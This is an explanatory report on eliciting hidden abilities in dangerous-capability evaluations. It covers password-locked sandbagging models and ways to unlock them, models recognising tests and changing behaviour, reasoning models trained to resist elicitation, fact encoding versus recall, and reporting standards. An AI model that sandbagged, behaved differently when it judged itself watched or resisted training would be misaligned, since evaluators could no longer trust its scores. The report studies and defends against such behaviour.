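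In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) went on to study where in the network to make the change. They propose that, in the series of layers a language model uses to process text, early layers record whether to underperform and a later layer uses that record to determine the answer. On this account, erasing the record too early fails because the model writes it again, and erasing it too late fails because the model has already settled on its answer.

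A change at one well-chosen layer restored performance in 28 of 33 runs on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, which recovered only when Tan and colleagues inserted the activations that the password produces, without the password itself. The exact content of the password mattered little, which might help an evaluator who doesn't have it, though these experiments again used only multiple-choice science questions.

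### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) look for signs of underperformance in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. They ran each model on 400 questions, once with a prompt asking for honest answers and once with one asking for wrong answers. They then linked the heads whose outputs varied together and sorted them into groups. All four models had fewer links within groups when they were underperforming.

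The team switched off a small share of the heads that had lost the most links. This raised Mistral 24B's accuracy on MMLU from about 24 to 53 per cent, while switching off random heads didn't help. Across the four models, accuracy with honest prompts fell by at most 1.25 points. When the team also trained the selected heads on four correct demonstrations, Mistral reached 71 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

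These four models underperformed because a prompt told them to, so there was no trained-in lock to undo. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked versions of Mistral from *The Elicitation Game*. They didn't use the password for these models, and instead estimated honest behaviour from runs in which they wrote the start of the model's answer.

| Accuracy on password-locked models | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
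|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| Training selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |

Training selected heads did much better than fine-tuning, but no better than simple prompting. The weak result for fine-tuning seems to contradict earlier work. This may be partly because the main experiments used only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. All of Niyigaba and colleagues' tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the method can restore the ability to produce long work such as a program.

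Access may determine which method an outside evaluator can use, because grafting and switching off heads require white-box access, while fine-tuning requires only grey-box access.

### Whether models recognise tests

A locked model responds to a string that its makers chose, whereas a model that sandbagged by itself would first have to recognise that someone was testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models whether each of 500 conversations came from a test or from ordinary use. They scored the answers by the chance that a model would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5.

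Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training to follow instructions improved the scores more than model size did, and extra reasoning made no reliable difference.

Much of this came from recognising the format. In a second experiment, Nayan and colleagues included ordinary requests written like benchmark questions and test questions written like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well before dropped to about chance. Evaluators could therefore make tests harder to recognise by writing them like ordinary requests, at least for models of this kind.

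Cues about testing also changed what models did. When a harmful request said that a grader would assess the reply, compliance across 35 models fell by an average of 4.8 points. Saying that the situation was real lowered compliance by 5.8 points. These drops are evidence about willingness to comply and don't show that any model hid an ability. The models best at recognising tests weren't consistently the ones whose behaviour changed most, so a recognition score is a poor guide to whether a test result will hold in use.

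Nayan and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so leading models may do better. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, cite earlier evidence that leading models can tell when they are being evaluated. In their own tests, current leading models sometimes reasoned openly about holding back during training when they had enough information about that training. They did so more often when they found the information in their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it. The researchers judged that the models could reason this way but mostly lacked a tendency to act on it.

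### Trained locks and strategic concealment

The main objection to all these experiments is that a lock may be easier to undo than real concealment. A locked model follows a simple trained-in rule, whereas a model that hides an ability strategically might do so case by case and resist attempts to elicit it. A method that works on every locked model could therefore still fail on cases of strategic concealment, which matter most.

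Greenblatt and colleagues concede much of this. The training that locked their models also taught them to give good answers, so those answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. To test whether locks are fragile because developers add them late in training, they also trained small models on a toy task that were locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations, but still only a small number. This suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on adding the lock late, though a toy model with 18 million parameters provides little evidence about deliberate concealment.

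Taylor and colleagues also warn that locked models may be easier to elicit but harder to detect. Cedar never had to work out when or how to underperform, so its written reasoning showed no sign of sandbagging. A model that had to plan its concealment might reveal the plan in its reasoning. But it might also perform well whenever it suspected training and sandbag elsewhere, in which case a single demonstration wouldn't remove the underperformance.

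Le and colleagues also tested grafting on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to underperform whenever the prompt suggested a test. These models had no fixed password, and grafting still recovered 95 to 101 per cent on multiple-choice questions. But when the models gave free-form answers, it failed in three of four usable runs. It is unknown whether grafting would work on naturally occurring sandbagging.

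The most direct evidence that models can resist elicitation comes from Jang and colleagues, who trained reasoning models to underperform deliberately on biology and AI research tasks. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore the abilities. If a model deliberately fails every attempt at a task, the training has no successes to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues' models had been trained to imitate a weaker model, so some of their attempts succeeded and could be reinforced.

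The biology experiment imitated the set-up that Wallace and colleagues used for gpt-oss. It shows that a lack of improvement during that kind of training is weaker evidence of inability than it seems, though it doesn't show that gpt-oss held anything back. Supervised training on harmless example solutions quickly restored the hidden abilities, and monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could detect the underperformance. Evaluators with good demonstrations should therefore use them as well as reinforcement learning.

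Good demonstrations may not exist for some abilities because no tester can do the task, and they may be hard to produce for open-ended work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability during a test from holding back on safety work, such as reviewing code for flaws. A person or a weaker model usually judges safety work without an answer key, so a model that reports the easy flaws and withholds the hard ones could look competent.

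### Trying a method before relying on it

An evaluator with fine-tuning access can run this kind of check on the model she is testing. A colleague locks some copies on harmless questions, leaves others unlocked, and keeps the passwords secret. The evaluator then applies the procedure planned for the real test, with the same number of demonstrations and budget.

Suppose one copy of the model underperforms on all questions about looms. It scores 20 per cent when locked and 80 with the password, and the evaluator's procedure raises the locked score to 78, recovering 97 per cent of the gap. A second copy underperforms only on questions about linen, scoring 25 per cent when locked and 80 with the password. Her demonstrations are all about wool, and they raise the linen score only to 28, recovering 5 per cent of the gap. When she adds one demonstration about linen, the score rises to 76, recovering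 93 per cent.

She now knows that her demonstrations have to cover every kind of question on which she wants to rule out underperformance. The unlocked copies show how much the procedure improves a model that isn't underperforming deliberately. If she then applies it to the original model and finds no improvement, she has good evidence against a hidden ability of the kind she practised on, but weaker evidence against one hidden in some other way.

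## Sorting failures into capacity, stored information and retrieval

Even when an evaluator has good evidence that a model isn't refusing or hiding an ability, the model may still get questions wrong, and the reasons can differ from one question to the next. The weights may have lacked the capacity to store a fact, the model may never have learned it in training, or the model may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Psychologists were already distinguishing between the last two explanations in people in the 1960s.

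### Words that people recall only with a cue

In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) analysed results from 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words grouped by category, with each category's name before its words. For example, "crimes" might come before "treason" and "theft". The students had to remember the words but not the category names. In the test, half wrote on blank numbered lines, while the other half had sheets that listed the categories.

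The students with category names recalled more words on all nine versions of the list, though on one version the difference could have been chance. The gap was widest on a 48-word list in which every word had its own category. Students recalled about 16 of those words without the names and about 36 with them, a gain of 19.8 words, or 126 per cent.

Both groups had heard the list under the same conditions, so the names on the sheets could not have affected what they learned. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words were still available in memory but not accessible without a cue.

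A category name also helps people guess, since someone who reads "crimes" might write "theft" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing on the list with the smallest clear difference. Students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than students without them, and a guess had about a 5 per cent chance of matching a word on the list. Guessing would therefore add about 0.16 correct words, but students with category names got 1.7 more correct.

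The same comparison is easier with a language model, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and the evaluator can question the same model with and without a cue. Tulving and Pearlstone's "available" information corresponds to what the weights encode, and their "accessible" information corresponds to what the model can recall. Capacity comes from research on neural networks and has no counterpart in their experiment. In the loom example, a capacity failure would mean that the network was too small to hold the Halvorsen's linen setting along with everything else it learned.

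### How much the weights can hold

Researchers measure capacity by training models on invented data whose information content they can calculate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of imaginary people. Each person's birth date was one of 67,200 equally likely dates, so it contained log₂(67,200), or about 16, bits of information. The city where a person worked added no information, because the employer determined it.

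Across a range of sizes and designs, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a birth date takes up the equivalent of eight parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the finished model to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce its capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

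Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. The measure is the space that the trained model saves when it helps to compress the data:

bits memorised = bits in the random data − bits needed to describe the data with the model's help

Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. As the researchers increased the number of strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,100 strings. The models were small, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues regard their results as a lower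 bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model could use to answer questions, while Morris and colleagues measured how well a model predicted meaningless strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a third estimate of about 0.78 bits per parameter, from small models that memorised random labels. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the task and the training.

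Even the low estimates leave plenty of room for one subject. Suppose a specialist field consists of 100,000 separate facts of 50 bits each, or 5 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would take up 2.5 million parameters, less than 0.04 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Models store useful facts much less efficiently when those facts are scattered among junk text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and gave the model 100 exposures to each useful fact, it stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. At that rate, 0.05 bits per parameter, storing the imaginary field would take 100 million parameters, still only 1.4 per cent of the model.

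Capacity may matter more if a model is meant to know everything. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites other researchers' estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

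The experiments with junk text also show that capacity and encoding are hard to separate. Networks trained with and without junk were the same size and so in principle had the same capacity, but the one trained with junk stored far fewer of the facts that mattered. Most of the loss disappeared with more exposures to each fact. An evaluator who sees only that a fact is missing can't tell whether the model needed more parameters or better training text.

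### Profiling 2,150 facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) puts capacity and missing training data in one category and focuses on separating encoding from recall. The researchers extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably train on, and tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google. A language model wrote the questions and used web search to remove those with more than one correct answer. The researchers then checked by hand the facts that were hardest for the strongest models.

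Each fact has ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

- Two questions test encoding. Both give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the point where Paterson's name appears. One asks the model to continue the sentence, and the other asks for the bassist's name.
- Four questions test knowledge without the article. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask in reverse which band he formed. One of each pair stays close to the article's wording, while the other sounds like ordinary speech.
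- Four questions are multiple-choice versions of those in the previous group.

Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without it. Thinking here means writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer. The researchers calculated a score for each question:

question score = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model passes a question if it scores above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, and knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. These definitions produce five profiles.

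| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Thinking reduced that to 11 or 12 per cent. In models trained to reason this way, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without it.

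Model size had more effect on encoding than on recall. Among Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85 per cent of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures became more common because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

Rare facts were hard to recall even when models had encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Specialist knowledge that could help someone cause harm is probably more like the rare facts, so closed-book questions may understate how much of it the weights contain. But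 Calderon and colleagues tested only Wikipedia and caution that other sources may give different results. Developers also filter some dangerous subjects out of training text, which would produce more encoding failures.

### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking helps models recall facts such as where a band first played, even though that shouldn't take much reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that at least one is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find a fact it has already stored, by first writing down related details that act as cues.

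Greater variety can't explain the gains in models trained to think, because their correct answers became more consistent. It may explain the results for Gemma 3, whose developers hadn't trained it this way. When asked to reason step by step, most of the Gemma models were more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but were less consistent.

Inference is harder to rule out as an explanation for why thinking helps. Thinking recovered less than 20 per cent of the facts that models had not encoded, a far smaller share than for encoded facts, which suggests that it mostly helps with recall. But Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They still prefer the recall explanation because each question asks for a single fact.

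Under either explanation, a dangerous-capability evaluation run with little or no reasoning can miss answers that a user would get by choosing a higher effort setting. Whether the model recalled or inferred the answer matters less to that user than to a developer deciding what to filter from the training text.

### What the encoding test supplies

In the encoding questions, the prompt includes all of the source text before the answer. The source texts have a median length of 100 words. A model that completes the sentence has therefore retrieved the fact with the help of a strong cue, which an ordinary user wouldn't have without the article.

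The context may also let the model work out an answer it never stored. Morris and colleagues point out that producing a text doesn't prove a model memorised it, since a model can add two numbers without having seen the sum. Calderon and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing answers that were hard to guess and by excluding thinking from the encoding test. Excluding thinking prevents written reasoning, but a model can still make a simple inference while producing its first word. The low scores of the smallest Gemma model suggest that the articles usually don't give the answer away, although a model that small is also poor at understanding text.

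A better check, similar to Tulving and Pearlstone's estimate of guessing, would be to give the same task to an equally strong model whose training ended before the article and the events in it. If that model completed 10 per cent of the sentences correctly, an encoding rate of 95 per cent would be somewhat too high. For the Halvorsen, the evaluator could show the model the manual page up to the linen setting. If the page also says that cotton needs six turns and that linen needs one more, the model can find the answer by adding, so a correct answer would not show that it had stored the setting.

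The definitions also create part of the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but it must pass all four to count as knowing the fact. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and the results are independent. It will count as encoding 99.8 per cent of the facts but knowing only 81 per cent.

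Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller than this. Other results also suggest that most of the gap is genuine. When Calderon and colleagues counted only the two questions asked in the article's own direction, GPT-5 still failed on 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded. Differences in phrasing had no significant effect in any of their 104 comparisons. Strong models therefore do seem to fail often to produce what they can complete in context, but the exact percentages depend on how many questions a model has to pass.

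### Recognising an answer

People can often recognise something they can't recall. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name, which we may not remember until we see it in a list. An evaluator might therefore hope to measure what the weights contain with multiple-choice questions, because the correct answer is among the options.

However, a recognition test can miss some of what a person remembers. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 pairs of words until they had two perfect trials. When he showed them the second word of each pair, they failed to recognise about 10 per cent of these words. The first word of a pair had been a better cue for the second than the second word itself. A model could likewise fail a multiple-choice question about a fact that it would produce in a different context. Tulving and Pearlstone also considered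 comparisons between recall and recognition only partly relevant to availability, because a recognition test supplies the whole answer and the person only has to judge it.

The same problem affects one of Calderon and colleagues' conclusions. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a weakness known as the reversal curse. In their tests, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, models did about as well or better in reverse. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the connection in both directions and had trouble only with recall.

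But a multiple-choice question lets a model use a fact in its original direction even when the question is reversed. When the model has to say which band Paterson formed and "Love and Money" is one of the options, it can check whether that band's bassist was Paterson. The correct choice is good evidence that the model stored the fact in some form, but weaker evidence that it stored the fact in a way that lets it recall the band from Paterson's name.

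### Knowledge that shows only inside the model

A model may never output some of the answers it stores. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote books. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer to the sample if it was missing.

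They then scored every answer in two ways. External scores used only what the model's output reveals, such as the probability it gives to an answer. For the internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. Knowledge of a question is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one:

knowledge = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

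If there are two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs. A method that orders five of them correctly scores 0.83.

Internal scoring revealed more knowledge than any external method in all three models. The average relative difference was 40 per cent, the same as between scores of 0.5 and 0.7, and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The classifier was trained on other questions, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answers itself.

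For 9 per cent of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A user who asks one of these questions will therefore rarely get the correct answer, but the failures don't show that the weights lack the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, but their test is closer to recognition than to recall. The classifier judges answers that already exist, so it doesn't help a user who has no candidate answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may be ordinary encoded knowledge that the model would express in a suitable context. An evaluator with white-box access could test this by finding questions with a high internal score but no correct samples, then checking whether a strong cue or a little fine-tuning on other questions leads the model to answer them correctly.

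### Information a model can use only when it is in the prompt

A model may have trained on a sentence and still be unable to use everything that follows from it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) connect this to old experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across in a maze. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats ran to the right places, which showed that they had learned the locations before they had any use for them.

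Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models usually lack this kind of latent learning. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to answer questions that resemble the sentence, such as whom Plato taught, but may not be able to say who taught Aristotle. The same model can easily answer both questions when the sentence is in its prompt.

They propose retrieving the original training example and putting it in the prompt. In their experiments, an "oracle" that always found a relevant example improved performance on many of these tests. A real search system will sometimes fetch the wrong text, so the experiments show only what good retrieval could achieve.

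In these cases, the model has stored the fact in a form that supports one use and not another, so they don't fit neatly under either encoding or recall. This is another reason not to infer from a good open-book result that the document was new to the model, since the developer may have trained on it. If so, removing it from the training text would affect the model's answers less than the open-book gain suggests, because the model couldn't use much of it without the prompt.

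### Sorting by where the information is

Researchers who study memory in language models often sort it by location. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, distinguish four kinds:

- parametric memory, in the weights;
- contextual memory, in the text the model is working with and the activations it produces;
- external memory, such as documents that a search tool can fetch;
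- procedural or episodic memory, which is a record of events and progress across sessions.

This division is about where a piece of information is, whereas Calderon and colleagues' profiles are about why an answer failed to appear. The two can be combined, because a model may fail to use information in any of the four places. For instance, it may miss a fact in the middle of a long prompt, which is a kind of retrieval failure even though the fact is in the context.

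Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing a model on the same questions in three settings: with its weights alone, with a fixed collection of documents, and with live search. This separates what the model can do from what information it had. The three-setting test is more immediately useful for dangerous-capability evaluations than the fourfold division because developers and evaluators can control the documents and the search tool.

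Researchers haven't settled on these categories. *Memory in Large Language Models* notes disagreement about whether the documents in a search system count as external or contextual memory. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead divide memory into three families: memory outside the parameters, memory inside the model, and stored experience that helps an agent improve. They count temporary activations as parametric, whereas Zhang and colleagues count them as contextual. Han and colleagues use terms from psychology only as vocabulary and warn against treating a model's memory as equivalent to a person's.

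### Whether the division helps an evaluator

The best argument for sorting failures into capacity, encoding and recall is that each one predicts what would restore the answer.

| Reason for failure | A cue without the answer, or more thinking | Brief training on other questions | A text that contains the answer | Training on the missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps only at the expense of other knowledge |
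| Encoding | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps |
| Recall | Often helps | Often helps | Helps | Helps |

These predictions matter when choosing safeguards. If a cue or brief training restores the answers, removing a document from the web won't protect anyone, because the knowledge is already in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models that partly test the table. Their filtered models behaved as it predicts for an encoding failure. Their models with circuit-breaking recovered after unrelated training, as in a recall failure, but often failed even with the answer in the prompt. The table doesn't predict this for any type of failure, so circuit-breaking needs its own category.

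Refusal, sandbagging and answers in a format the grader rejects don't fit these categories, so an evaluator has to deal with them before sorting the remaining failures.

Capacity adds little as a category for individual failures. The calculation with 100,000 facts suggests that a large model would rarely run out of room for one subject, and an evaluator can't tell capacity failures from encoding failures using the first three columns of the table. The category is more relevant to very small or heavily compressed models. For other models, an evaluator can follow Calderon and colleagues and count both kinds as encoding failures.

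A more serious limitation is that many dangerous capabilities are skills. Calderon and colleagues could test whether a model had encoded a fact because the fact had a source text and one correct answer. A new problem, such as why a particular loom is producing uneven cloth, has no source text that leads up to its solution. A model could know every fact in the loom's manual and still be unable to diagnose the fault. Zhang and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which consists of facts and relations, from ability, which is a process for carrying out a task.

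Agent tasks combine all three kinds of failure. In one attempt at a hacking exercise, a model might recall a command, misread an error message, forget a password it found an hour earlier and choose a poor plan. A single label for the whole attempt would hide most of this. Fixing one problem may also do little. If a task has three steps and the model has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each, it succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. Removing every failure at one step raises that only to 25 per cent. An evaluator can still sort failures at particular steps by reading the log and rerunning a step with a cue or the missing fact.

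The division is therefore most useful for tests of factual knowledge and for the factual parts of longer tasks. It is also affordable for these uses. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of profiling a frontier model on all their questions at about $500, and suggest omitting the multiple-choice questions or taking fewer samples to reduce it. The labels should describe what the evaluator observed, such as "answered after a cue that did not contain the answer". "Stored in the weights" is an inference from that result, and it could be wrong if the cue allowed the model to guess.

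Two well-known studies of dangerous capabilities, both from 2025 and earlier than the profiles by Calderon and colleagues, already separate some of these causes. Wallace and colleagues distinguished refusal, browsing and further training in their work on gpt-oss, and O'Brien and colleagues compared knowledge in the weights with knowledge in the prompt. It is unclear whether any published dangerous-capability report has used the full division into capacity, encoding and recall. Calderon and colleagues tested that division on Wikipedia facts, and it would need a trial on specialist subjects, where source texts are rarer and developers may have filtered some out.

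## Writing the evaluation report

Few readers of an evaluation report could repeat the tests, even if the report were very detailed. As McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the developer may have tested a private version of the model or used private questions. Readers then have to judge the tests from the report alone.

### What a reader needs to judge a score

The table lists what to include, and the mistake a reader might make if it is missing.

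| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether it is the one on release | Taking an early copy's score for the product's |
| Whether refusal training and filters were on, and how many questions the model refused | Taking refusal for inability |
| Documents, hints and examples in the prompt | Crediting the weights with supplied content |
| Tools, including internet access | Crediting the model with what it looked up |
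| Scaffold | Comparing scores from different harnesses |
| Token limit, number of attempts and how the evaluator chose between answers | Taking a small budget for a lack of ability |
| Training data, method and number of steps | Assuming the original model could already do the task |
| Human baseline: who took the test, and with what help | Comparing a model that had the manual with people who didn't |
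| Uncertainty, and the number of runs | Treating a chance difference as real |
| Evidence that elicitation worked | Taking a weak method for a weak model |
| What the evaluator did not try | Treating the score as a ceiling |

Readers learn little from the number of attempts unless they know how the evaluator chose between the answers. In a sample paragraph that McCaslin and colleagues offer as good practice, evaluators generate five answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, this method gives it a score of about 83 per cent. A user without the answer key couldn't choose so well, so the report should also give the average score for a single attempt.

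The report also needs to explain what its uncertainty figure covers. An interval calculated from one run usually accounts only for which questions happened to be in the test, even though the model might answer the same questions differently on another run. CAISI analysed 22 leading models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate several sources of variation together. It found that in many cases this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

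The best evidence that elicitation worked is a trial on locked copies of the same model, which have been fine-tuned to hide an ability. The evaluator reports the share of that ability she recovered. If she could not fine-tune the model, she can instead report how many failed runs she read and what caused the failures.

The last entry in the table lists methods the evaluator did not try. AISI's checklist already covers methods that failed, but an evaluator who never fine-tuned the model has no failed fine-tuning to report, and a reader might assume that she had tried it. For tests of factual knowledge, she can also add a column that sorts failures into encoding failures and recall failures.

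### What existing conventions ask for

STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. McCaslin and colleagues, who work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and Stanford, developed it with advice from 23 experts. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor evaluation could in principle meet it if its developer described the evaluation fully. Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit.

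Three of the criteria concern elicitation. The first covers which version of the model the developer tested and whether that version was the one released. If the developer tested only an earlier version, it must estimate how much that version's capability differed from the released model's to get full credit. The second covers which safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get around them. For full credit, the developer must describe how much effort the testers put in, for example in hours, or explain why nobody tried.

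The third criterion requires at least "a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation", including prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolds. Full credit also requires the fine-tuning dataset, the process for designing prompts, limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Under this criterion, "we fine-tuned the model" would be far too vague. None of the three criteria requires a trial on a model with a known hidden ability, or a general list of untried methods.

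The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also sets a standard for the testing itself. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception by the model. The glossary in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the requirement becomes more demanding as methods improve.

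Signatories must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" and the tools and scaffolds they expect users to have. This is close to Redwood Research's idea of a bounding adversary. The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, so a score just below a danger threshold may not be low enough.

Each signatory describes its elicitation in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report includes comparisons between versions of the model, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and all results relevant to understanding the serious risks. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

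In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US federal standards institute that houses CAISI, asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. NIST says the practices should support "validity, transparency, and reproducibility". According to a comment from Princeton University, the draft has three stages and begins by asking evaluators to define their objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them. The comment urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective because accuracy alone is not enough.

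For elicitation, the draft of NIST AI 800-2 matters most in tests of agents. The international network NAAIMES recommends separate exploratory, tuning and evaluation tasks, but its July 2026 guidance does not cover agent tests (NAAIMES, 2026). It refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 and METR's protocol, among others, for more on designing scaffolds, agent reliability and configuring the test environment.

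The fourth convention is pre-registration. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators set their goals, design and plan the evaluation, and then record the plan before any testing. They may change the plan later, but they have to document and justify the changes. Readers can then see whether an evaluator chose the analysis after looking at the results.

An evaluator can pre-register her elicitation procedure, even though she can't list in advance the prompts she will discover. She registers which tasks she will use for development and which for the final test, how much she will spend, and what result would make her stop. She then logs each prompt as she tries it.

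### Which conventions are binding

None of the four is binding in itself. STREAM and PREP-Eval are researchers' proposals, and NIST released its draft for voluntary use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU code as voluntary.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by following the code or by other means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". According to the overview, the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, begin on 2 August 2026.

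A company could therefore meet its legal obligations without publishing the details recommended in STREAM. Readers outside the AI Office would know that the company had tested the model, but might not be able to tell whether a low score was due to the model's limited ability or to the way it was tested.

### What system cards disclose

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, also called model cards or model reports. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it used a helpful-only version to test covert influence operations, so readers have less reason to suspect that refusals lowered that score. The statement doesn't specify what tools the model had or whether anyone had trained it for the task. It also applies only to that test, which is why STREAM calls for developers to label the version used in each evaluation.

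Public accounts of GPT-6 Astra are more informative about the material supplied to the model, because Socket's description of ExploitBench lists what the test provides. But OpenAI's reported refusal rate on Astra's cyber jailbreak tests measures the safeguards, so it can't replace a score from a helpful-only version of the model.

The Opus 5.5 disclosure is therefore more useful on helpful-only testing, and the Astra disclosures are more useful on tools. None of them establishes whether the developer fine-tuned the model on dangerous tasks before scoring it. A reader would need that information for both models to estimate what someone with stolen weights could do.

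Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the EU code's section on elicitation, but it covers older models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These entries show that Anthropic varied the computation, but a reader would still need the actual token limits to compare the scores with another model's.

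*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. STREAM came out after those reports, so any gaps reflect only what developers chose to include without a shared checklist.

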